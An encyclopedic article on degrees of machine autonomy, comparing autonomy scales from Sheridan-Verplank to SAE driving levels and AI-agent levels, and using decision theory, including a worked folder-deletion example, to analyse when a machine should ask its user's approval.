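# Degrees of machine autonomy and when a machine should need a user's approval to act

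## What it means for a machine to act with or without approval

Many machines share a task with a person. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course while the pilot watches. A defibrillator reads a patient's heartbeat and then either delivers a shock or prompts a bystander to press the button. Engineers use the term "human-machine system" for one or more people and one or more machines that carry out a task together. In every such system, someone has to decide how much the machine does without a person's approval.

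The machine's share of the work is usually called automation. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, defines automation as a device or system that does all or part of something a person used to do. Under that definition, what counts as automation changes over time. The electric starter motor counted when drivers still used a hand crank but no longer does, while cruise control still counts.

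Degree of autonomy (or level of autonomy) is a narrower idea, meaning how much of a task a machine decides and carries out without a person's involvement. It differs from authority, which in aviation means the power to take actions the operator cannot override. The Airbus A320, MD-11 and Boeing 777 all have protections that act without the crew's approval to keep the aircraft within set limits of flight, but the protections differ in authority. The A320's crew can exceed the limits only by switching off some of the computers, while the MD-11 and 777 have "soft" limits that the crew can push through.

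### The ten-level scale

The best-known ranking of degrees of autonomy came out of work on undersea robots. By the 1970s divers were reaching depths beyond which the work became seriously dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do unfamiliar seabed jobs by itself. The practical alternative was a teleoperator, a vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance with help from a modest computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how the person and the computer might divide the work.

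According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and was not intended in the original report as guidance for designers. Earlier thinking had relied on a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts of what people do better and what machines do better. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, recounts the complaint that such a list encourages engineers to look for places where a machine can replace a person. A scale with intermediate levels allows for decisions in which both take part.

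Most later writers quote the scale as worded in a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, though they often credit it to Sheridan and Verplank. The two versions differ at the lowest levels. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases those levels of the original as a person doing the whole job until the computer takes over to carry out the decision, while the 2000 version begins with a computer that offers no help. The short wording also predates the 2000 paper. The National Research Council had printed a nearly identical list three years earlier and credited it to a 1987 work by Sheridan. Sheridan's *Automation as alien* (2014) even gives a version with nine levels. Because the versions vary, it is unwise to rely heavily on a level's exact number.

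A home heating controller can operate at any of these levels of autonomy. Suppose the house has electric heating, the price of power is about to triple for two hours on a January evening, and the controller calculates that lowering the living room from 21 degrees to 18 would save money.

| Level | What the machine does | The heating controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts. | The resident looks up the price and turns the dial. |
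| 2 | Lays out all the options. | The display lists every possible setting with its cost. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few. | The display shows 21, 19 and 18 degrees. |
| 4 | Recommends one option. | The display recommends 18 degrees, and the resident turns the dial or leaves it. |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves. | A phone message proposes 18 degrees. The heat goes down only after the resident taps "yes". |
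| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person stops it in time. | A phone message announces 18 degrees in ten minutes. The heat goes down unless the resident taps "no". |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person. | The heat goes down and a message follows. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request. | The heat goes down, and the resident learns of it only by opening the log. |
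| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so decides. | The heat goes down, and a message follows only if the software rates the change as worth reporting. |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person. | The controller sets the temperature every evening, and the dial does nothing. |

Levels 1 to 4 differ in the advice the machine gives, but the resident makes every decision. Levels 5 and 6 are the only ones where her answer to a particular proposal determines whether the machine acts. From level 7 up, the machine cools the room without waiting for her answer, and the levels differ mostly in whether it tells her afterwards.

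Different machines can have different levels of autonomy. In 1997, the National Research Council supposed that most people would be happy with an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or above, but would keep a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or below, if they had one at all. Its follow-up volume, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), advised lower levels for tasks with more uncertainty and risk. It also warned that the levels are qualitative and relative, so a machine at level 8 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 4. Later writers have proposed rival schemes, and Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejects the premise that more automation must mean less human control.

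### From approval to veto

Levels 5 and 6 can look almost alike on the resident's phone, where she gets a message with a proposal and a button to tap. If she always answers in time, the results are also alike, because the heat goes down only if she is in favour. The results differ only when she doesn't answer, in which case the room stays at 21 degrees under level 5 but cools to 18 under level 6.

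People often don't answer, because they are asleep, driving or away from their phones. If the controller sends 100 proposals over a winter, the resident might miss 30 of them. At level 5, the room stays warm and she pays the full price on all 30 evenings, including those when a cooler room would have bothered nobody. At level 6, the room cools on all 30, including the evening when her grandmother is staying with bronchitis. Choosing between the levels therefore means choosing which mistake to risk when she doesn't answer. That choice depends largely on how bad each mistake is and whether anyone can undo it. The resident can warm a chilly room again within an hour but can't undo an electric shock.

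Some tasks leave no time to wait for approval, as level 5 requires. If a person must act within a set time, Sheridan argues, the automation should take control, at least to give the person time to recover. He asks how long it should wait before doing so, but the scale gives no figure. Level 6 requires only a "restricted time" for the veto, so how much control the user has depends on how long that is. Two days' notice and a reliable way of reaching the user bring level 6 close to level 5, while a five-second countdown makes it the same as level 7 for anyone who isn't looking at the screen.

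Approving is also morally different from failing to object, because approving is something the resident does. If she never saw the message, she can fairly protest that she agreed to nothing. Cummings describes the scale as chiefly a matter of who has the authority to make the final decision. On that reading, level 5 is the last level at which the decision always rests with the person. At level 6 she can block the decision, but it goes ahead without her if she does not.

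### What each arrangement asks of the person

In the strict sense, approval means that the machine acts only after a person explicitly agrees to the specific action it proposes. Aviation researchers also call this management by consent. The person has to be available, understand each proposal and judge it individually, even though many proposals have nothing wrong with them. If she approves one without reading it, the machine still acts.

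Under a veto, the machine will act unless a person stops it, usually within a set time. If 95 out of 100 proposals are sound, approval takes 95 yeses, while a veto takes five noes. But the person still has to find the five bad proposals, which means reading all 100 unless the bad ones stand out in some way. When they don't, a veto saves a lot of attention only if she stops reading the proposals, which removes the protection it was meant to give her.

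Supervision means that the machine acts without asking while a person watches and can intervene. Veto and supervision together are called management by exception. The difficulty with supervision is tedium. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. People find it very hard to hold focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, according to Cummings, but a shift or a long flight lasts hours. A supervisor who does notice trouble must work out what has gone wrong before taking over, and Sheridan warns that this sometimes takes much longer than the designers expect. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, who typically remains responsible for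 abnormal conditions.

Standing permission is approval that a person gives once, in advance, for a whole class of actions. In October, the resident might tell the controller to lower the temperature by up to three degrees whenever the price passes a set threshold. The controller can then do so without asking her again. This arrangement requires her to anticipate what January evenings will be like, including for the grandmother, and to remember when January comes that the permission is still in force.

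None of the ten levels specifically describes supervision or standing permission. At level 7, as the National Research Council explains it, the operator learns what the machine has done but cannot influence the decision, so a supervisor who is ready to switch the machine off belongs somewhere between levels 6 and 7. The controller is harder to place because it runs at level 7 or higher on any given January evening, but the resident gave it permission in October. Two people may disagree about whether it acts "with approval" because one is considering the permission in October and the other is considering the action in January.

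### What an approval covers, and whom it affects

A person can approve a single action or a plan made up of many. In the late 1970s, the operator of an experimental mechanical arm at MIT could store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt and start it with one button. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and repeated the cycle. Otherwise the routine ended. The operator approved the routine as a whole, without approving each half-turn or being able to know how many there would be, but a stop button could halt the arm at any point.

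When a user approves a whole plan, the machine can ask far fewer questions. The user's approval can also be better informed, since a step that looks odd alone may make sense beside the others. But plans run into circumstances that the user did not foresee, and a vaguer plan leaves more decisions to the machine. If the resident approves "keep tonight's heating under two pounds", she has approved little more than an aim, and the controller might achieve it by switching off the radiator in the nursery. The same problem arises with an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Its user may approve the task without knowing what the steps will be.

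The scale refers to only one person, "the human", but in practice the user who approves an action and the people affected by it are often different. For example, a resident may approve a heating change that leaves the lodger upstairs cold. In air traffic control, the person approving is even further removed from the people affected. The National Research Council noted in 1998 that handing an aircraft over to another controller has easily predictable consequences, but that the effects of sending an instruction to an aircraft are less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. A controller who approves such an instruction accepts a risk on behalf of a crew and passengers who never saw the proposal. Refusing can affect other people too, for instance when a controller rejects a correct warning.

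### The grounds of the dispute

Liberty, paternalism, efficiency and responsibility all bear on whether a machine should need approval to act. The argument from liberty is that people are entitled to govern their own homes, bodies and affairs, and a machine that acts first takes away some of that control. Overriding users for their own good is paternalism, or "technology paternalism" when coded rules do the overriding. It may prevent a harmful mistake, but it may also treat a competent adult as a child. Asking for approval takes the user's time and attention, but it gives the user a chance to catch errors. When an action goes wrong, somebody should answer for the harm, and it is often unclear whether that should be the user, the operator or the maker.

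Researchers can measure how often the machine is wrong, how often the person refuses a bad proposal, how long she takes to answer, what harm the delay causes, and whether her attention fades after many messages. The results may differ between a cockpit and a kitchen. Measurement cannot settle whether an adult may turn down a setting that really would be better for her, how much risk she may accept on behalf of a child, or whether her silence should count as consent.

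Responsibility involves both facts and values. An investigation can establish who pressed which button and how many seconds they had to understand the situation, but whether it is fair to blame them is a value judgement. Efficiency is also partly a matter of values. A meter can record how much the controller saved over the winter, but someone must still decide how much money would make up for the night when the grandmother was cold.

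## How staged schemes classify degrees of autonomy

The Sheridan-Verplank scale treats a job as a single decision that a person and a machine share. But most machines do several things at once, and the person working with them often does more monitoring than deciding. Later schemes tried to account for this, and they differ mainly in what they rate. Some rate each function of a task separately. Others classify machines by what they have authority to do without asking, by who must watch the road, or by the role left to the user. Several of these schemes explicitly include user approval, but the levels used for self-driving cars do not.

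### Dividing a task into functions

A machine can gather and analyze nearly all the information a person needs and still leave the decision to her. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, describes acquisition as sensing and recording data, analysis as mental work such as inference and holding facts in memory, selection as choosing among alternatives, and implementation as carrying out the choice. Each function gets its own level on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, so one machine has four ratings.

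A defibrillator that prompts a bystander to press the shock button rates high on acquisition and analysis because it senses and interprets the heartbeat without help. It delivers no shock until the bystander presses the button. A model that shocks by itself has the same ratings for acquisition and analysis, but higher ones for deciding and acting. The two devices are at least two steps apart on the ten-level scale, although they differ only in whether someone must press the button.

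Parasuraman and colleagues presented the ten-level scale as a scale for decision and action selection, according to *Automation in Aviation*, a review by the American research organisation MITRE. Asking for approval is therefore a middle level of automation for one of the four functions in their scheme. The other three functions can be fully automated without changing whether the machine asks for approval.

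Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also objected to giving each task entirely to either the person or the machine. They wanted intermediate levels that would keep the operator involved, so that she would know what was going on and cope better if the automation failed. They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and carrying it out, and assigned each role to the person, the computer or both. They used ten of the possible combinations as their levels, from "manual control" to "full automation".

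Their scale requires approval at level 6, "blended decision making", where the computer picks an option and carries it out if the person consents. At level 7, the computer alone draws up the options, but the person must choose among them. Moving from level 6 to level 7 therefore returns the choice to the person, but they can no longer suggest other options. Which level leaves the person more control is debatable, so the level numbers are a poor measure of it. An older five-step scale by Endsley and Esin Kiris, which MITRE also cites, was clearer on this point because it included "consensual AI", which acts only if the operator agrees, and "monitored AI", which acts unless the operator vetoes.

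### Grading authority

Organisations already grade how much a subordinate may do alone, and Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, applied the same idea to machines in work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Miller writes of a "supervisor" and a "subordinate", which leaves open which of them is the machine. There are seven grades of authority:

| Grade | What the subordinate may do |
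|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act, with no duty to report. |
| Inform | Decide and act, but report it. The supervisor cannot intervene. |
| Override | Decide and act until the supervisor steps in. |
| Approval | Make a plan, but start only after the supervisor has approved it. |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan. The supervisor chooses one and decides who carries it out. |
| Monitor | Comment on a plan that the supervisor is making. |
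| None | Nothing. |

Override covers both a veto and supervision, because the two sides may or may not agree on a period during which the subordinate has to wait. Miller warns that the supervisor might intervene too late or make the system unstable by intervening, and leaves the supervisor to manage these risks.

Each part of a mission has its own grade, so a machine does not have one overall grade. Miller's example is a drone that has to photograph a target. The operator might require approval for launching an aircraft, give full authority for the flight to the target, accept only a recommendation about the photograph and ask for a report on what follows. Resources have grades too. The software might use its own company's drone freely but need permission to borrow the battalion's. Where policy requires a person to approve every release of a weapon, Approval is the most authority the machine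 can have for any task involving one. If the operator cannot inspect individual flight-control commands, the machine must have Full or Inform authority over them.

### The driving levels

The best-known scheme today is the standard J3016, in which SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation for cars. The US road-safety regulator has adopted these levels. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the car does all of the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car does not need a driver to take over within its permitted areas and weather, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

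The boundaries between levels depend on who drives, who watches and who takes over when something goes wrong. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes the definition of Level 2 at length. The driver must do whatever driving the system doesn't, supervise the system, intervene to keep the car safe, and decide when to switch the system on or off. Switching it on gives it a kind of standing permission until the driver switches it off, and the standard doesn't cover whether the car should ask before particular manoeuvres during that time.

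SAE levels are limited in two further ways. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, so a Level 2 car does not become Level 4 if its driver falls asleep. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the scheme also leaves out automatic emergency braking. Such braking would rank near the top of the Sheridan-Verplank scale because the car acts without asking anyone.

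Drivers also struggle to tell from the levels what they are supposed to do. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, proposes telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That would make it much clearer to people when they have to keep watch, but someone who is "driving" would still not know whether the car will change lanes without their approval.

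### The user's role beside an AI agent

AI agents raise the question of approval more often than cars do, because an agent may take dozens of different actions during one request. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They treat this as a design choice separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple one that runs calculations all day in the background has a lot.

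"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates each with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an **operator**. She plans the research and opens the web pages, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a **collaborator**. She and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 she is a **consultant**. The agent asks her for advice on its plan and sources, and she can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to do its work herself. At level 4 she is an **approver**. The agent plans and researches alone, and turns to her only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password or needs her approval for a consequential action. At level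 5 she is an **observer**, who can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

The name "approver" for the user's role at level 4 is a little misleading, because approval is strictest at level 1. A level 1 agent that proposes an action on its own initiative waits for the user's approval before acting, while a level 4 agent asks about only a few actions. Before work starts, the user can list the kinds of action that need her approval, such as logging in to a website. For actions not on the list, the agent has to recognise which ones are consequential enough to ask about, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard to do reliably. They also worry that users who have lost interest will approve actions without thinking.

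Some newer work measures autonomy as an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys tests of "agenticness", or how far a system has the characteristics of an agent. Autonomy is one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time, and the paper defines it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Under that definition, making an agent ask first does not lower its autonomy, since it could have gone ahead without guidance. Users need to know what an agent is permitted to do as well as what it can do. The paper cites a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

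### One lane change on several scales

Suppose a car that can keep its lane and speed on a motorway, and change lanes by itself, is catching up with a slower lorry. One version of the car displays a suggestion to overtake and stays behind the lorry until the driver presses a button on the steering wheel. The other version has no such button and signals and pulls out by itself. Their hardware and software are otherwise identical, and in both versions the driver must watch the road all the time and take over if something goes wrong.

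| Scheme | Driver must confirm | No confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan-Verplank | Level 5 | Level 6 if the driver has time to cancel, otherwise about 7 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues: decision | Middle | High |
| Parasuraman and colleagues: the other functions | High | High |
| Endsley and Kaber | Level 6, blended decision making | Level 9, supervisory control |
| Miller | Approval | Override |
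| SAE | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Feng and colleagues | Close to level 4, approver | No good fit |
| Lassiter and Bent | Same capacity | Same capacity |

If a Level 2 car no longer asks the driver to confirm lane changes, it moves up one or two levels on the Sheridan-Verplank scale. Its SAE level stays at 2, because the car still steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A buyer who knows only that a car is Level 2 therefore cannot tell whether it will ask before changing lanes. Cars at higher SAE levels could also ask for approval. A Level 4 car that asked its passenger to confirm every lane change would still be Level 4.

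The schemes disagree because "autonomy" can mean either the ability to do a job without help or freedom from outside control. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness. The two cars are equally self-sufficient, since either can complete the manoeuvre unaided and either may need rescuing when it makes a mistake, but they differ in self-directedness. The SAE levels mostly follow self-sufficiency, as does the capacity that Lassiter and Bent describe, while Miller's grades follow self-directedness.

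The car that doesn't ask is hard to place among the five user roles. It consults its driver less than a level 4 agent does, which suggests level 5. But an observer at level 5 has only an off-switch, whereas this driver can turn the wheel whenever she likes, a power that Feng and colleagues give to the collaborator at level 2. They designed their scheme for software that works on a computer, so the poor fit is not a serious flaw. But it shows that how often a machine asks and how easily a person can take over are separate matters, which a single scale has to combine.

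### What a single number hides

Miller makes a similar complaint, using a travel booking to distinguish three dimensions of autonomy. The first is abstraction: a traveller might tell an assistant only to get her to Los Angeles on Monday, or she might specify the website, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The second is authority, which depends on whether she asks to approve every choice or just expects the tickets. The third is aggregation, such as whether the assistant can spend $5,000 without asking or no more than $100. An assistant can have more autonomy on any of the three, but the Sheridan-Verplank levels describe only authority. A driver who approves "overtake this lorry" and one who approves "get me to the airport by six" are both at level 5, but the second has left far more decisions to the machine.

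A 2013 report on flight-path systems, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes several airlines that wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies. The airlines learned from experience that pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single order of levels, so they rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical section had studied the levels for five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the audience found them useful, and nobody did.

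Even on a single dimension, the order of the levels is open to dispute. Johnson and colleagues argue that a computer that filters a list of options may hold the real power, even though it seems to have less autonomy than one that selects an option. This can happen when the person has no other way of finding out what she could have done. Johnson and colleagues also object to calling a machine "fully autonomous" without naming the task. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The cars in a robot race run by the US Defense Department's research agency drove a set course with no human help, but they could not have gone to the shops for groceries.

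Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* replaces the single scale of automation levels with two axes, one for the amount of automation and one for the amount of human control. An airbag has high automation and low control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Riding a bicycle involves little automation and a lot of control, and riders would not want that changed. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants both to be high. Surgical robots show that this is possible, since automation lets surgeons make finer cuts than they could by hand. Shneiderman criticises the SAE levels for having only one dimension, and admits to having repeated the one-dimensional view in a textbook.

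The two axes suit the lane-changing car fairly well, because adding the confirmation gives the driver more control and keeps almost all of the automation. But neither axis has a unit. If the driver presses the button without checking her mirror, it is hard to say how much control the button has given her. Shneiderman also accepts that people can have too much control, citing an interlock that keeps a pilot from engaging reverse thrust before the aircraft is on the ground. A two-axis chart can place such a device without showing whether a confirmation button helps anyone.

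### What the levels leave out between person and machine

A more radical objection is that the levels divide up work that cannot be divided. Johnson and colleagues note that Sheridan and Verplank originally drew each level as two columns, one for the person's functions and one for the computer's, with arrows between them showing which steps depended on which. Later writers dropped most of this when they shortened the table to a list of the computer's functions. The table's original title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied them to whole teams of people and machines.

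Johnson and colleagues restore the lost detail by listing what the person and the computer need from each other at every step. Their worked example combines parts of levels 6 and 8. To approve an action sensibly, the person needs to know what it is, the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. The computer needs her approval and may also need any constraints she wants to place on the action. If a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request, the person loses the chance to direct the choice and no longer sees the alternatives, even though the rise in autonomy looks modest.

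For the lane-changing car, this kind of analysis covers questions that the levels leave out. A driver who must confirm a lane change needs to know whether the car has detected the motorcycle coming up fast behind her. If the message reads only "Change lane?", she has to look for the motorcycle herself, and if she doesn't look, her approval adds nothing to the car's assessment. The car may also need information about her plans, such as whether she wants to leave at the next exit. Two cars at level 5 can therefore differ greatly in how well they support the person who approves.

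Canellas and Haga make much the same criticism of SAE Level 2. They compare the driver to one of two teammates on an assignment. The other teammate has all the instructions, while she has been told only that she may have to finish the work at any moment, without notice, and that any failure will be entirely her fault. In their view, Level 2 assumes that whatever jobs the automation doesn't do are complete, coherent and within the driver's abilities.

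The critics do not agree on a remedy. Johnson and colleagues want machines to become better team players, with a mutual obligation to coordinate. Shneiderman rejects the comparison, arguing that computers are not teammates and that designers make better tools when they stop thinking of them that way. If the machine is a teammate, a request for approval is part of a conversation to which either side may contribute, whereas if it is a tool, the request is a control, like a switch, and the main question is whether the person can operate it well. Either way, the designer has to work out what the person needs to know before answering, and the machine's level on an autonomy scale won't help with that.

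### The defenders' replies

The debate peaked in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author from 1999, with replies from other specialists. Kaber acknowledged many of the criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. The article proposed adding to each level a description of how people respond to it, both in normal operation and when something fails, so that designers could look up the likely effects of their choices. Kaber also defended the levels as convenient and cautioned against discarding them before there was a replacement.

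Jamieson and Skraaning saw little value in a convenient model that predicts badly, and they doubted that finer levels would predict any better. A meta-analysis seemed to support the levels, but only four of its 18 studies had used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the results might hold for simple laboratory tasks but saw little sign of them in skilled, complex work. They also argued that a theory can be wrong even if nobody has a better one, and that clinging to it may delay the search for a replacement.

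Kaber's critics are right that the lack of an alternative is no evidence that levels predict anything. But designers still have to make decisions, and Kaber's point is stronger as practical advice than as a defence of the theory. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) moved towards this more modest position. It recommended using levels at the start of a project to find out which divisions of work are feasible, and then bringing in other methods, including the analysis of interdependence that Johnson and colleagues had developed. Designers can then use both levels and a study of teamwork, for different purposes and at different stages.

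Other defenders of levels accepted that the level alone does not determine everything. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's worries about its usefulness in design. In Wickens's account, functions and levels combine to produce an overall "degree of automation", and higher degrees bring trade-offs. Endsley also kept the levels, but as one variable in a larger model. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley also describes a problem that no choice of level removes. The more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know when they have to take over.

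The most damaging criticism may have come from Sheridan, one of the inventors of the original scale. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as doubting that the division of work between people and automation could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Canellas and Haga add that Sheridan singled out the driving categories as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. Critics who fault the original scale for failing to guide design are objecting to a use that Sheridan had disowned.

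The levels describe a particular step in a particular task reasonably well, provided that the writer names the scheme and the step. They have been much worse at predicting how people will perform. Cummings took roughly this view in the 2018 exchange, according to Kaber's summary, which records the objection that levels are useful in design only for classifying a system.

### Who does what, and who should

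Classification still helps buyers, regulators and investigators. If a manufacturer states that its car requests approval before every lane change and that the driver must supervise throughout, a buyer knows this before driving the car. A regulator can check the claim, and an investigator can compare it with what happened in a crash. No single scale conveys both facts, so a useful description needs at least two entries, one for approval and one for supervision.

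The description does not specify whether the driver should have to confirm. Parasuraman and colleagues hoped to provide an objective basis for deciding what to automate, but their criteria come from outside the classification. These include the effects on human performance, the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision, so someone has to measure the performance and judge how serious an error would be. SAE does not try to provide such a basis, and states that its levels are not a specification and impose no requirements.

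Feng and colleagues come closer to a rule by proposing that an independent body issue certificates stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate in a given setting, with a given model and set of tools. To find an agent's level, a tester would first let it work alone, then add more and more help from a user until it passed the test. But the same low level could describe a capable agent whose designers made it wait for permission or an agent that is not good enough to finish alone, and a user would want to treat the two quite differently.

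A lower level of autonomy also doesn't guarantee a lower risk. In another of their examples, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent can't do so without a user. If the level 4 agent needs only one simple approval, the two carry similar risks. How much protection the approval provides depends on whether the user would ever refuse it, and on what she would lose by refusing when the agent was right.

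## When asking first is worth its cost

Refusing a proposal protects the user if it is bad and leaves her worse off if it is good, and answering takes her time either way. The efficiency argument about approval is based on comparing these effects. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can turn this comparison into a rule for when a machine should ask.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

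Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out such a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in her calendar. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that she wanted this help. The program could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask her whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

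Call the probability that the user wants the action p. The expected utility of acting is p times the value of a wanted action, plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one. Doing nothing has an expected utility of the same form, based on the value of failing to help her and the value of rightly leaving her alone. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line. Doing nothing is better when p is low and acting is better when p is high. The lines cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*:

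p* = L / (L + G)

G is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing, and L is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing. A machine that cannot ask should act only if p is above p*.

Asking adds a third line. Asking is usually a little worse than acting at once if the user wants the action, because the question takes time, but much better if she doesn't. The line for asking therefore tends to cross the line for doing nothing at a low value of p and the line for acting at a high one. These crossings are the two thresholds in Horvitz's rule. The machine should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act without asking above the upper one. If asking is too burdensome, its line passes below the point where the other two cross, and the machine should not ask at any value of p.

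The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. If a user ignored its question, LookOut treated the silence as a no, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

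Horvitz also looked for ways to make questions and mistakes less disruptive. Users took longer to turn to the calendar after opening a long message than a short one, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened a view of the whole week and let the user finish the task.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a laptop and finds an old folder. If the user wants the folder gone, deleting it saves her 10 minutes. If she doesn't, deleting it means she spends 90 minutes redoing the work inside. Answering a question takes her 1 minute, and leaving the folder alone neither saves nor loses her any time. Assume she never refuses a deletion she wants.

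Deleting without asking is worth 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. A perfect approver refuses every deletion she doesn't want, so asking her is worth 10p − 1. Asking is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.10. It is better than deleting without asking if 10p − 1 is greater than 100p − 90, which holds when p is below 89/90, or about 0.989. The agent should therefore ask for most values of p.

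Real users sometimes approve actions they should refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when it appeared among the coding agent's permission prompts. A user who refused at that rate would let through 86.4% of unwanted deletions, so she would lose an average of 77.76 minutes for each unwanted proposal, plus the minute spent answering. Asking her is therefore worth 10p − 77.76(1 − p) − 1 minutes, which is better than doing nothing only if p is above about 0.897 and better than deleting without asking only if p is below about 0.918.

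| Probability that she wants the deletion | Do nothing | Delete without asking | Ask a perfect approver | Ask an approver who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −85 | −0.5 | −74.4 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −40 | 4 | −34.9 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.95 | 8.6 |

Most of the collapse happens at the lower end. An agent can safely propose a deletion that a perfect approver probably doesn't want, because the worst result is a wasted minute. The weak approver usually approves the deletion whether she wants it or not. If p is 0.5, asking her loses almost 35 minutes on average, so the agent should leave the folder alone without asking.

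At the upper end, asking instead of deleting saves 90 × 0.136 × (1 − p) minutes on average and takes 1 minute. The saving is smaller than it would be with a perfect approver, so it falls below 1 minute at a lower value of p. As the catch rate falls, asking becomes more like deleting the folder after taking a minute of the user's time. With a catch rate below about 11.1%, asking is never the best option.

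Even within the narrow range that remains, asking the weak approver saves very little time. At a probability of 0.9, it saves about 13 seconds compared with either alternative, while asking a perfect approver saves 8 minutes. The calculation uses the same catch rate for every kind of proposal, but a user might recognise a folder of her own work more easily than a tester recognises a dangerous command. Asking her would then be worth more.

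### Reversibility and delay

If the agent moves the folder to the recycle bin instead of erasing it, an unwanted deletion might waste only 5 minutes. The agent should then ask a perfect approver if p is between 0.10 and 0.80, and go ahead without asking if p is higher. It should never ask the weak approver, because her rare refusals would save less time than the questions take.

An irreversible loss makes a good approver more valuable. If the folder holds 900 minutes of work and has no backup, asking a perfect approver is best up to about 0.999. Asking the weak approver is best only between about 0.989 and 0.992, a higher and narrower range than before. Below that range, the agent should leave the folder alone. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for asking much more when the approver will notice a mistake than when they probably won't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety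 Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Judging by this example, the approver's catch rate should be on that list too.

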